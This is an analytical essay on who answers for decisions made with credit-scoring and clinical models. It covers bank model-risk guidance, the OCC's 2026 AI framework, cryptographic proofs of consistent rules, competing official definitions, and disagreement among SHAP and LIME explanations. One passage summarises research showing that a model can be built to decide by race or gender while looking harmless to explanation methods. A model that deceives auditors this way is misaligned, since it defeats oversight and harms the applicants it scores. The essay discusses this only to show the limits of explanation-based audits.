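If people and institutions are the only ones who can answer for a decision, a forum has to work out which of them should. Suppose a patient dies of sepsis after a model the hospital bought gave a low risk score. The vendor trained the model, the hospital set the alert threshold, and the doctor was reassured when no alert came. The vendor can say that it never told doctors to stop examining patients. The hospital can say that it had no access to the formula, and the doctor can say that the hospital had approved the system.

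Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. It arises in any large organisation, but buying a model from outside makes it worse. Górski observes that companies that share the work of developing and using a credit model may understand only their own part of it, sometimes because of trade secrecy.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a more radical problem, which he called the responsibility gap. If a machine learns its own rules, its makers may be unable to predict or control what it does, and it then seems unfair to blame them for its actions. On this view there may be nobody to blame, however thoroughly a court investigates.

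This argument is less persuasive for models that score patients or borrowers. These models usually don't change between training runs, so people can test them before relying on them. The pneumonia researchers of the 1990s could not list the faults in their neural networks, but they expected some and so did not use the networks on patients. A hospital that uses an untested model is taking a known kind of risk and can be held accountable for it.

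Bovens describes four strategies a forum can use to decide whom to hold accountable. It can hold the organisation to account as a single body, start with the person at the top, hold any member responsible for everything the organisation did, or judge each person by their own contribution.

If any member of a hospital could be held responsible for its decisions, a court could punish a night nurse for a choice the purchasing committee made. It is fairer to judge people by their own contributions, as medical disciplinary tribunals do with doctors. But a patient's family may never find out who set the model's threshold. They can avoid that search by making a claim against the hospital as a whole, and the hospital can then try to recover some of the money from the model's vendor.

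A hospital held liable for a model's error may recover little from the vendor because of their contract. According to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, AI vendors' contracts cap their liability at 12 months of fees, while courts are placing liability on the organisation that uses the system. If the hospital paid $300,000 a year for the model and lost a $2 million claim, it could recover at most $300,000. The vendor, which knows the most about the model, would then have the least reason to prevent the next error.

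### How a result arose and why it is right

An actor in Bovens's sense must both explain and justify. Burkart and Huber report a similar distinction from Biran and Cotton's 2017 review of explanation methods. Explaining a model means making its output understandable to a person, while justifying a decision means describing why it is a good one, which people can do even for a black box.

The explanation for the refused loan is that 80% utilisation, one missed payment and an income of 40,000 produced an estimated risk of 28.9%, above the lender's limit of 20%. A justification would have to show that those facts are true, that the lender may legally use them, that borrowers with similar scores default about that often, and that 20% is a reasonable limit for this kind of loan.

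Any part of the justification can fail while the explanation remains correct. If the missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name, the explanation still accurately describes how the formula reached 28.9%. If the lender had used marital status, it would have broken American law even if it explained the refusal perfectly.

Górski argues that European lenders should have to justify their refusals. The argument uses a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone arrives at a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is the reasons that support it. A judge, for example, may reach a verdict partly by intuition and then defend it with statutes and evidence. Górski thinks explanation methods often show borrowers how a decision was reached but not the reasons that support it, and cites research in which lawyers were unsure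 how to interpret the output of such methods. If that output could satisfy a right to explanation, Górski argues, the right would be a "regulatory fiction".

Górski reports that official European guidelines on automated decisions already call on companies to state which categories of data they use, how they build a person's profile, why the data are pertinent, and why the profile is relevant to the decision. A company cannot explain the last two with a list of SHAP values.

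Górski is right that an accurate account of the calculation does not settle whether the refusal was correct. But a lender might offer a justification that has little to do with why it refused. Suppose its boosted trees rejected someone mainly because of their postcode, which acted as a proxy for race. A bank officer could write a persuasive letter about the applicant's debts that hid the discrimination even though every statement in it was true.

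Górski suggests that language models could in principle write justifications from the facts of a case and the output of explanation methods. He warns that they can invent facts, and proposes adding logical rules to support them. The danger would be greater if convincing letters were easy to produce. A lender should therefore have to start with a faithful explanation and then defend the factors named in it. The American rule that stated reasons must be accurate covers the first step, and Górski's proposal would add the second.

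A court can sometimes accept a justification for a decision without an explanation of the model behind it. Górski notes that American courts tolerated the secrecy of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, when the decision had a separate rationale. Accepting that secrecy is reasonable only if the judge would have made the same decision without the score. A lender that refuses every applicant whose predicted risk is above 20% has no separate rationale.

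### Proving consistency without publishing the rule

A lender could justify its rule well and then not follow it. It might apply the 20% limit to most people and a 15% limit to a few, or change its formula after a complaint and claim that it had used the new one all along. *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and six co-authors from computer science and law, proposes a way for outsiders to detect this without seeing the rule. The aim is procedural regularity, which means that an institution fixes its rule in advance and applies it to every case.

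The method starts with a cryptographic commitment, the digital equivalent of putting a document in a sealed envelope and handing it to someone else. In a simple version, the lender publishes

c = H(formula and limit, r)

H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters, and r is a long random number that the lender keeps secret. Changing even one digit of the formula would produce a completely different string, and a good hash function makes it impractical to find a second formula that produces the same string. The lender is therefore bound to its formula, although nobody else can read it.

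The random number r prevents a rival from finding the formula by guessing. If each of the formula's four numbers had 1,000 plausible values, there would be a trillion possible formulas. Without r, a computer testing a billion of them a second could find the right one within about 17 minutes.

When someone applies, the lender also commits to the facts it used and the decision it made. It then produces a zero-knowledge proof that the sealed formula and limit, applied to those facts, give that decision. This kind of mathematical proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The lender shows applicants their own facts, and they, or more realistically a consumer organisation's software, can check the proof without learning the weights.

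The applicant with 50% utilisation, one missed payment and an income of 30,000 has an estimated risk of 19.0%. If the lender secretly applied a limit of 15% and refused the loan, it could not produce a valid proof, because the sealed rule would approve the loan. If the applicant sued, the court could order the lender to open the envelope and would know that the rule inside was the one that had been in force.

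This would give a forum better evidence than a copy of the lender's code, which by itself doesn't show what the lender ran on a particular day. But such proofs take far more computing than the predictions they concern, and they don't show whether the rule is good. The cost score would have passed, since the hospital applied it consistently. So would the refusal based on someone else's missed payment, unless the applicant saw the record and objected. Kroll and colleagues recognise that consistency doesn't guarantee fairness. An institution can also prove that its rule has other properties, such as ignoring a certain feature, but somebody must first define the property precisely.

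### When should the law demand an explanation?

Proofs of this kind are one alternative to explanation. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), by Finale Doshi-Velez, Mason Kortz and colleagues, examines when the law should require an explanation and when other evidence would be enough. They define an explanation as an account, in terms a person can understand, of how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a particular conclusion. It should identify the main factors, show whether changing one of them would have changed the result, or show why two similar cases had different results.

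They find that societies usually demand an explanation under three conditions. The decision must have affected someone other than the decision-maker. Knowing whether it was wrong must have some value, for instance because someone could correct it or pay compensation. And there must be some reason to think an error has occurred or will occur, such as a surprising result or doubtful data. They do not recommend requiring an explanation for every decision, because explanations take time and money and may constrain a system's design.

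The condition about suspected errors is a problem in lending. The applicant with somebody else's missed payment on their record has no reason to suspect a mistake until the lender mentions the payment. If applicants first had to show why they suspected an error, those with the strongest complaints might never get an explanation. American law avoids this by entitling every rejected applicant to reasons.

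Doshi-Velez and colleagues consider two kinds of evidence besides explanation. Theoretical guarantees, such as the proofs of Kroll and colleagues, suit requirements that people can state precisely. Statistical evidence, such as the audits of the sepsis model and the cost score, suits claims about many cases. A hospital answering for its choice of model should therefore produce performance figures, but a lender answering for one refusal needs an explanation, because an average cannot show that the lender used the right person's record.

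### How a bank answers for its models

American bank supervision combines these kinds of evidence with people who must answer for them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks had relied on models that badly underestimated their losses. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on the risks of relying on models. According to American Banker, the guidance gave each model a named owner, an independent validator, performance thresholds and monitoring obligations.

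Suppose our lender is a large national bank. It first records the loan formula's purpose, current version and owner in an inventory, because a supervisor cannot ask about a model that nobody has listed. A validator who did not build the formula then checks whether its data and method suit its purpose, and whether its predictions match what later happens.

For example, suppose a bank lends to 2,000 borrowers with an estimated default risk of 12%. The formula predicts 240 defaults, but 330 borrowers default, 90 more than expected. If borrowers defaulted independently, chance would typically move the total by only about 15 in either direction. A recession might explain the excess, because it makes many people default together, but the formula would still be underestimating the bank's current risk. The owner has to explain the discrepancy to the validator and propose a correction.

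In Bovens's terms, the validator is a forum inside the bank. Managers are both forums and actors, since they question the owner and answer to the board. The bank as a whole answers to government examiners. The validator's independence matters because a validator whose bonus depends on the owner's approval is unlikely to judge the formula harshly.

However, the comparison with actual defaults leaves out everyone the bank refused. Validation therefore holds the bank more accountable for making bad loans than for wrongly refusing applicants.

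### The guidance of April 2026

The agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. OCC Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026), announces the new version, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. The new guidance still covers validation, monitoring, and clear roles and responsibilities. Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management* notes that the agencies kept the three traditional components of validation and now expect stronger oversight of vendors' models, but are more flexible about organisational independence.

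The new guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy. It covers conventional credit models such as boosted trees, because it defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models.

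The most important change for accountability is that, according to the OCC, "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The earlier document was also called guidance, but American Banker reports that GAO, the congressional audit office, had concluded that it was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. KPMG explains that examiners can still criticise a bank if they link insufficient risk management to unsafe practices or violations of law.

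This is a weak form of accountability by Bovens's definition. Examiners can't criticize a bank just for never validating its loan formula; they must connect that failure to unsafe conduct or a broken law. But validation is meant to find faults before they do damage, and by the time examiners can make that connection, some borrowers may already have been harmed. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has demanded that regulators scrap broader recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism of banks.

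### The OCC's framework and its critics

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published a separate framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI, including in credit decisions. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the OCC now uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence, following a recent executive order.

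The framework has six parts: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Under oversight, a bank's board and senior managers "may" identify accountable executives and an owner for each use, supported by a complete inventory. Under risk, a bank may classify each use by the consequences of failure and the amount of human oversight that remains, rather than by technical sophistication. A simple formula used to refuse thousands of mortgages could then get stricter controls than a neural network used to sort the bank's post.

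These elements come from the old system, but they are now optional. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against its framework and does not intend it to create enforceable standards. *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026) notes that banks typically comply closely with such guidance, so the framework may have more influence than its optional status suggests.

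On 23 November, Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the OCC's AI framework for banks. *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports three objections. Better Markets says the OCC does not address the risk that a model will reject creditworthy people without a clear reason, and omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks. It also says the OCC is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

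The objection about responsibility is the strongest. Under the framework, a board "may" name an accountable executive, so it could name nobody. American Banker had already asked whether banks could name the person accountable for each AI agent they run, and the same question applies to a loan formula. The charge of inconsistency is fair but less serious. According to Morrison Foerster, examiners should not treat AI as a separate risk or require banks to set a separate limit on how much AI risk they accept, yet boards may set one. Those statements can be reconciled, but they give a bank little guidance.

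Better Markets is right that the framework adds no protection against unexplained refusals. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, though, the framework does acknowledge that opacity can make an outcome harder to explain, and the bank's legal obligations stay the same. Better Markets (2026) argued in August that regulators should enforce the existing duty to give specific, accurate reasons. It also wants the agencies to reverse the exclusion of generative and agentic AI and clarify who is liable when an autonomous system causes harm. Enforcement matters more for an ordinary credit model, because the exclusion does not apply to it.

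## Can a system have one of the three properties without the others?

A system can be transparent, understandable or accountable without being either of the other two, and a remedy that provides one missing property may not provide another. The table gives four invented cases. Three concern the lender, which here operates in a country where no law requires it to give reasons or hear appeals.

| Case | Transparent? | Understandable? | Accountable? | What would close the main gap | What would not |
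|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lender publishes every weight of a large neural network | Yes | No | No | Faithful explanations, or a simpler model | Publishing the source code too |
| The lender keeps its formula secret but tells applicants truthfully why it refused them | No | Yes | No | Access for an independent auditor | A clearer letter |
| The lender publishes its four-number formula and 20% limit, but nobody has to hear appeals or answer for mistakes | Yes | Yes | No | An official who must answer, and a body that can overrule the lender | More detail about the formula |
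| A company sells a well-tested heart monitor that nobody can follow, and must answer to a regulator and the courts for harm | No | No | Yes | A faithful explanation of each result, if doctors need one | Higher damages |

Anyone can inspect the published network, but a refused applicant could read a million of its weights and still not know why the lender refused the loan. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2025), a paper from a European think tank, makes the same point about language models, whose billions of parameters specify them completely but do little to help anyone understand them. ITI (2022), a trade association for technology companies, correctly adds that source code would not show how a system made a decision, though its members have a commercial interest in keeping code secret.

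Publishing the weights is still useful. A consumer group could run the network on thousands of invented applicants, find which changes to an application reverse a refusal, and write explanations that others could check against the same weights.

By contrast, applicants to the lender with the secret formula learn from their letter which facts counted and that 60% utilisation would have been enough. They understand their refusal but cannot check that the letter is true. Better wording would not change that, but an auditor with access to the formula could check the letter in minutes.

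ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, uses separate terms for these conditions. A "closed box" is a system from which outsiders can obtain only outputs, while an "opaque box" is one whose structure does not make its decision process intelligible. People call both black boxes, although the secret formula is only closed and the published network is only opaque.

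An applicant to the lender with the published formula can enter their record, see that a missed payment counted against them, and prove that it belongs to someone else. Without that missed payment, their risk is 14.2%, so they should get the loan under the lender's own rule, but the lender can still ignore them. Naming a responsible official would only partly fix this, because the official would also have to answer to somebody.

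The heart monitor's maker is accountable to a regulator. Suppose it told the regulator that the monitor misses 5% of dangerous rhythms, and a hospital then finds that it missed 18 out of 100. If the maker's figure were right, a result that bad would occur by chance only about twice in a million such samples. The regulator can ask how the maker tested the monitor and order it off the market, even though neither knows how the network classifies a heartbeat. The maker has to explain its own conduct, which it can do without explaining the network. But a doctor who wants to know whether a loose electrode caused a particular alarm needs an explanation of that result, and making the maker pay higher damages would not provide one.

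If a court gained power over the lender, it could hold the lender accountable for decisions made with either the published network or the secret formula, even if applicants saw and understood no more than before. The court could also order the lender to disclose its model or explain a refusal, but publishing or explaining a model does not by itself give a court power over the lender.

### Does accountability need transparency?

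NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's AI Risk Management Framework, states that "accountability presupposes transparency." It defines transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it. Under that definition the claim is too strong, because the heart monitor's maker can be accountable even if patients and doctors have seen only the monitor's results.

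But the regulator needed to know the promised miss rate and how many rhythms the monitor had missed. If the maker had hidden its tests and the hospital had kept no records, the regulator would have had nothing to judge. Accountability therefore requires transparency to the forum, but not to everyone.

*Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a guide to European rules on AI and data protection, gives the example of a university that might not want students to know how its algorithm detects cheating in exams. A regulator could still hold the university to account by examining the algorithm in confidence. Even if the university used cryptographic proofs, the regulator would have to know enough to decide what the university should prove.

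A possible counterexample is a law that makes the maker of a monitor pay for every injury the monitor causes, however careful the maker was. A court would then need to know only that the monitor caused the injury. But this is closer to insurance than to accountability in Bovens's sense, because the maker never has to justify anything. The people affected also need some information where a forum waits for complaints. Even under such a law, a patient who did not know that a monitor had influenced their treatment would be unlikely to make a claim.

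Sources also disagree about whether a forum has to understand the model. ITI considers understanding how or why a system made its decision critical to accountability. USACM, the US policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists, took a different view in its *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017), which covers credit and healthcare among other fields. According to IT World Canada's *What happens when an algorithm is sexist?*, the statement's accountability principle holds institutions responsible for their algorithms' decisions even if they cannot explain how the algorithms reached them.

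The computer scientists have the better general rule, because if accountability depended on explanation, a lender could escape responsibility by choosing a model that nobody could explain. The trade association is right about some disputes over single decisions, though. A court cannot easily decide whether a lender refused someone because of their marital status without knowing which factors the model used. But to decide whether a company tested a heart monitor properly, the court needs the test records.

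The two bodies also mean different things by accountability. ITI describes it as an organisation's commitment to make sure its AI systems work properly and to set up ways of demonstrating this. The lender with no appeals process could sincerely make that commitment without being answerable to anyone.

### Does understanding need a faithful source?

Suppose the lender told its applicants, "We refuse anyone who uses more than 60% of their available credit." This rule is easy to understand, and it gives the refused applicant good advice, because cutting utilisation from 80% to 60% would get them the loan. But it is a false description of the model, which would approve them at 80% if the missed payment were removed from their record. An applicant who believed the rule would have no reason to check their payment record.

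An explanation can be incomplete and still give understanding, but what it states has to be true. For example, the explanation "60% utilisation would have been enough if nothing else had changed" leaves out most of the formula, but it is true of this applicant.

TS 6254 is more permissive. It allows explanations for end users to focus on things they can control, and to put ease of understanding ahead of faithfulness to how the system works. That is harmless if it means leaving out technical detail. But the lender could also use it to defend the false 60% rule, which is easy to understand and concerns something applicants control.

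The specification's definition of an explanation leaves a similar gap, because an explanation can express either a "rationale" or a "justification". A rationale identifies causes that affected the system's decision. A justification, in the specification's sense, is information that would be enough to choose that decision, whether or not the system used it. If the lender's boosted trees refused someone because of their postcode, a letter that cited only the applicant's debts could count as an explanation, provided the debts were sufficient grounds for refusal. That letter would still break the American rule on accurate reasons. A hospital or lender that cites TS 6254 in a contract should therefore ask for rationales.

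The specification also defines "behavioural accuracy" as how well the outcomes that follow from an explanation match the system's actual decisions. Testing the 60% rule on applicants with clean payment records would show that it fails this measure. The letter about debts might still pass, because an explanation can lead to the right decision for the wrong reason.

An applicant cannot tell just by reading a letter whether it faithfully explains the model's decision. Either someone with access to the model has to check the letter against it, or the applicant has to be able to run the model on changed facts. People can therefore understand a decision without inspecting the model, but they cannot know that they have understood it unless someone can inspect or test the model.

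### How official bodies define the terms

Official definitions distinguish the three properties differently. The table compares the American framework, two ISO/IEC documents, two provisions of the EU's AI Act, the computer scientists' principles of 2017, and ACM's revised list of nine principles, published in October 2022 as *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems*. ITI reproduces the definition of explainability from ISO/IEC 22989, an international vocabulary for AI, and *Transparency Obligations* quotes the AI Act's recital 27.

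| Document | Transparency | Explainability or interpretability | Is explainability part of transparency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework (2023) | Information about the system and its outputs is available to people who interact with it ("what happened") | Explainability represents the system's mechanisms ("how"). Interpretability gives the meaning of its output ("why") | No |
| ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) | Appropriate information is made available to relevant stakeholders | The system expresses the important factors behind its results in a way people can understand | No, it has its own definition |
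| ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) | Appropriate information is communicated to relevant stakeholders | A given audience can comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour | No |
| AI Act, recital 27 | Traceability and explainability, plus telling people that they are dealing with AI, deployers what it can do, and affected people their rights | No separate definition | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 13(1) | Deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately | No separate definition | In effect, yes |
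| USACM principles (2017) | In the statement's title, but not among its seven principles | Explanations of an algorithm's procedures and of particular decisions | Unclear |
| ACM principles (2022) | Documentation of how developers chose and tested data and models | Interpretability concerns procedures. Explainability concerns particular decisions | No, they are separate principles |

The European view of explainability as a part of transparency is older than the AI Act's final text. PANELFIT, an EU-funded research project, divides the transparency requirement into traceability, explainability and communication. ITI also treats explainability as part of transparency, even though it takes its definition of explainability from ISO/IEC 22989. In TS 6254, by contrast, the concept of explainability does not include transparency, and NIST calls transparency, explainability and interpretability "distinct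 characteristics that support each other".

Even a single organization's definitions change. In a draft taxonomy, NIST (2021) considered a system transparent if its output was sufficient to evaluate compliance. It grouped transparency with explainability and interpretability because all three concern how people perceive a system, and it listed accountability separately among guiding principles. Two years later, NIST paired transparency with accountability instead, and it is now revising the framework again.

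The 2022 ISO/IEC definition of transparency requires information to be "made available", so a lender that posts a 600-page file on its website could claim to meet it. TS 6254 deliberately replaced "made available" with "communicated", which suggests that the information has to reach people. ISO/IEC 12792 (ISO/IEC, 2025), published two months later, catalogues facts that organisations might disclose about AI systems and uses both ideas. Its introduction describes stakeholders as receiving relevant information, while a later clause refers to making information available.

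ISO/IEC 12792 does draw one helpful distinction, between the transparency of a system and that of an organisation. Organisational transparency concerns how an organisation communicates its activities and decisions. For the lender, this would include disclosing who chose the 20% limit and who can overrule a refusal. A court or regulator needs those facts and could not find them by inspecting the formula.

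Sources that separate explainability from interpretability disagree on what each term means. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) uses interpretability for how a model works internally and explainability for why it made a particular decision. The American framework reverses this, using explainability for "how" and interpretability for "why".

Treating transparency and explainability as separate properties is clearer. If explainability is part of transparency, the lender that published its whole network has failed to be transparent, and the one with the secret formula has partly succeeded. An official then has no simple word for what each lender still lacks. In a related objection, *Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) argues that writers and lawmakers increasingly use "transparency" to mean communication through explanations, when it used to mean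 visibility. Whoever writes an explanation also chooses what other people see, as the lender with the secret formula does in every letter.

The European approach has the advantage that one broad term covers traceability, explanations and notice of people's rights, and a lawmaker may want all three. The problem is that a company can supply only one of them and claim to have met the whole duty.

### A transparency duty that documents can meet

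According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72*, the AI Act requires transparency from high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, because some of them are opaque and complex. The aim is for deployers, the organisations that use a system, to understand how it works. Article 13(1) therefore ties transparency to understanding by requiring systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output".

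CERRE explains that providers, the companies that supply these systems, will meet the duty mainly through written instructions for use. The Act lists what the instructions must cover, including a system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, but doesn't specify how detailed they must be. CERRE suggests building on model cards, which many developers already publish. Model cards can supply much of the required information, but CERRE says only that they may "possibly to some degree" help deployers interpret outputs.

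Suppose the lender buys a credit model with a card that lists its AUC as 0.78, describes the two million loans in its training data, and notes that it is less accurate for people with short credit histories. A validator could use all of this, but it would not help a loan officer facing the refused applicant to tell whether the missed payment mattered, or whether removing it would change the result. A court might decide that such a card falls short of Article 13(1) because the officer still cannot interpret the output, though the provider could point out that the card covers nearly everything on the list.

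The applicant would not even receive the card, because Article 13 is addressed to deployers and does not mention the people they score. If the lender had built the model itself, it would be both provider and deployer and would write the instructions for its own staff. Applicants would have to rely on other provisions, such as Article 86. CERRE interprets that article as a right to learn what role the AI system played in a decision, but not to have the system's output explained, although the article also covers the main elements of the decision.

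The American rule on model cards for health records had a similar weakness, because it directed the cards to clinicians when they were more useful to the staff who choose software. The government could have redirected the cards to those staff instead of abolishing the requirement.

In 2022, ITI complained that the draft AI Act used "transparency" for interpretability in one article and for telling people that they are dealing with AI in another. The adopted Act still uses the word in both senses. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) found that the proposed Act and research on explainable AI used "transparency" and "explainability" in fundamentally different senses, and called for common definitions so that regulation would lead to suitable technical practice. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, argue that the Act exposes companies to liability and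 will deter investment because it uses "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably.

They propose their own definition, under which a system is transparent if people without a technical background can both access and understand its internal mechanisms. A company could then not call a model transparent just because it had published the model's million weights. But the definition again combines access with understanding, and even the loan formula might not meet it.

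Better definitions would not be enough, because few regulations say what makes an explanation "sufficient", as Ramachandram and colleagues observe. CERRE recommends using guidelines or technical standards to set more specific interpretability requirements for each field. For lending, a standard could require that a loan officer can identify the facts that counted against an applicant, and work out what correcting them would change, using only what the provider supplies. Regulators could test this with real loan officers, and have some time to prepare because the EU has postponed Article 13 for credit scoring until December 2027.

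## Do explanations of black boxes give people what they need?

A good explanation of a black box should describe the model faithfully, help people make better decisions with it, and help those affected get wrong decisions reversed. An explanation can do one of these and fail at the others. A doctor can read a faithful explanation and still miss the model's mistake, and a borrower can receive sound advice on qualifying for a future loan that is useless for challenging a refusal.

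### Same accuracy, opposite explanations

Suppose the invented lender trains two new models on two yes-or-no facts: whether an applicant has missed a card payment, and whether a credit agency has put a warning marker on their file. Among past borrowers, 20% had both and the rest had neither. Of those with both, 30% defaulted, compared with 5% of the others. One model uses only the missed payment, and the other uses only the marker. Each model predicts a 30% risk of default for the past borrowers who had both and 5% for the rest, so no test on the old records can distinguish the two models.

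A new applicant with both facts on file gets a risk of 30%, 20 points above the average prediction of 10%. If SHAP treats the features as independent, it attributes all 20 points to the missed payment in the first model and all 20 to the marker in the second. Both explanations are correct because the models are different. The difference matters for applicants who have only one of the two facts on file. If someone who has never missed a payment has a marker that belongs to another person, the first model gives them a risk of 5% and the second gives 30%. With a 20% limit, the lender would approve them under the first model and refuse them under the second.

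Another version of SHAP, given by Popoola and Sheppard (2026) in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, would hide this difference because its formula accounts for which features occur together. Since the marker always came with a missed payment, each fact gets 10 points, whichever model the lender uses. These scores are a reasonable account of how much each fact reveals about the prediction, but a false account of what the model uses, since half the points go to a fact it ignores.

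### Explanation methods that disagree about one model

Explanations of a single model can also conflict. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies who regularly used explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP. Twenty-two said they almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One recalled a loan denial in which a bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

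This kind of conflict can arise even with the four-number loan formula. The study's methods included Gradient, which measures how quickly the score changes as a feature changes, and Gradient × Input, which multiplies that rate by the feature's value. The table shows the results of both for the refused applicant, along with those of SHAP, which here compares the applicant with the average one.

| Feature | Gradient | Gradient × Input | SHAP |
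|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation (80%) | 0.025 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| Missed payment (one) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Income (40,000) | −0.02 | −0.80 | 0.20 |

Gradient ranks the missed payment first, while the other two methods rank utilisation first. Income appears to lower the risk under Gradient × Input, because any income subtracts from the score, but to raise it under SHAP, because this applicant earns 10,000 less than the average. Every number in the table is correct, and the results seem to contradict each other only if the reader assumes that the methods measure the same thing.

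Krishna and colleagues measured disagreement in several ways. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same rank in both explanations. For the top two features in the table, Gradient and SHAP have a feature agreement of 1 and a rank agreement of 0.

The researchers compared six explanation methods on four datasets. The methods disagreed more on German credit data, which had 20 features, than on the COMPAS data about defendants, which had seven, perhaps because more features allow more possible rankings. For a neural network that sorted news stories by topic, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. However, LIME and SHAP ranked the parts of images in nearly the same order.

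They also showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. About a third of the reasons people gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was. Another third were that one explanation better matched the person's intuition. Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb to resolve the conflicts, five had no way to resolve them, and only two suggested measuring fidelity.

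People looking for a model's faults can miss them if they choose the more intuitive explanation. Suppose a doctor sees two explanations of a pneumonia prediction, one in which asthma lowers the risk and another in which it plays no part. The doctor might well reject the first as absurd, although it could be the one that shows what the model has learned.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This would spare users from having to choose between conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be wrong about the model.

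### Models that mislead the explainer

Some companies may prefer an unfaithful explanation. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) that someone can build a classifier that decides by race or gender alone but looks harmless in most LIME and SHAP explanations. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes an explanation method meant to resist such models.

A lender's model that decides by gender alone refuses all the men or all the women, so an auditor could catch a model this crude by counting refusals.

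Comparing outcomes can miss subtler unfairness. Popoola and Sheppard imagine two loan applicants who are identical except for the group they belong to. The model approves both, but it counts debt more heavily against one and income more heavily in favour of the other. A little more debt might therefore lead the model to reject only one of them. Popoola and Sheppard argue that post-hoc methods cannot certify that a model judges both groups by the same rules.

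If they are right, a regulator should not accept a lender's SHAP charts as proof of fairness. The charts may still give the regulator a reason to investigate, but the regulator would need access to the model to do so.

### Does the type of model determine the explanation?

In the example of the missed payment and the marker, the two facts always occurred together in the old records, which is rare in real data. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, tested how often accurate models make the same prediction for different reasons in practice. The study trained four kinds of tree-based model, including XGBoost, and a logistic regression on 24 datasets. It kept only the cases on which all five models made the same yes-or-no prediction, about 68% of the test cases on average. For each pair of models, it then compared the SHAP feature rankings.

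In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. Thackshanaramana attributes this difference to trees' ability to learn interactions, for example that experience counts for more in people with more education. A logistic regression has to spread such an effect over separate weights, even with more training data.

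In 76.8% of pairs, at least one of the top three features differed. For defendants in the COMPAS data whom both models rated high-risk, the leading factor was prior convictions in XGBoost and age in the logistic regression.

The study probably overstates the role of model type. Two models that both answer "yes" can give quite different probabilities, so they are less alike than "same prediction" suggests. The study also used one SHAP algorithm for the trees and another for the logistic regression, which may have added to the gap. The result Thackshanaramana regards as central is that pairs of XGBoost models trained on the same data with different random seeds agreed perfectly, while XGBoost and logistic regression disagreed substantially in 61.9% of cases. But XGBoost uses little or no randomness at its default settings, so the models in each pair were probably identical. The comparison between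 different kinds of tree is more informative and shows a smaller gap.

How much this finding matters depends on the explanation's purpose. An American lender has to state the factors it actually considered, so its notice must match the model it used. The notice is not wrong just because another model would have given other reasons. The finding is more troubling for anyone who reads an explanation as a fact about the person, such as a judge who concludes that a defendant is dangerous because of their age.

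It also means a company can choose its explanations by choosing its model. On census data about income, sex was consistently among the top three features in the logistic regression but not in XGBoost. A company worried about an audit for sex discrimination could pick XGBoost and point to its SHAP values.

Thackshanaramana suggests averaging the correlations between several models' explanations of a case, and not treating any one explanation as definitive if the average is below 0.5. This score would show whether the reasons depend on the choice of model, but not whether they are faithful to the model in use, so a low score would not excuse a lender from giving reasons.

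### Clinicians who saw biased predictions

Even a faithful explanation helps a doctor only if it leads to better decisions. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians notice when a model is wrong. According to The Hospitalist, the participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. Each participant read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

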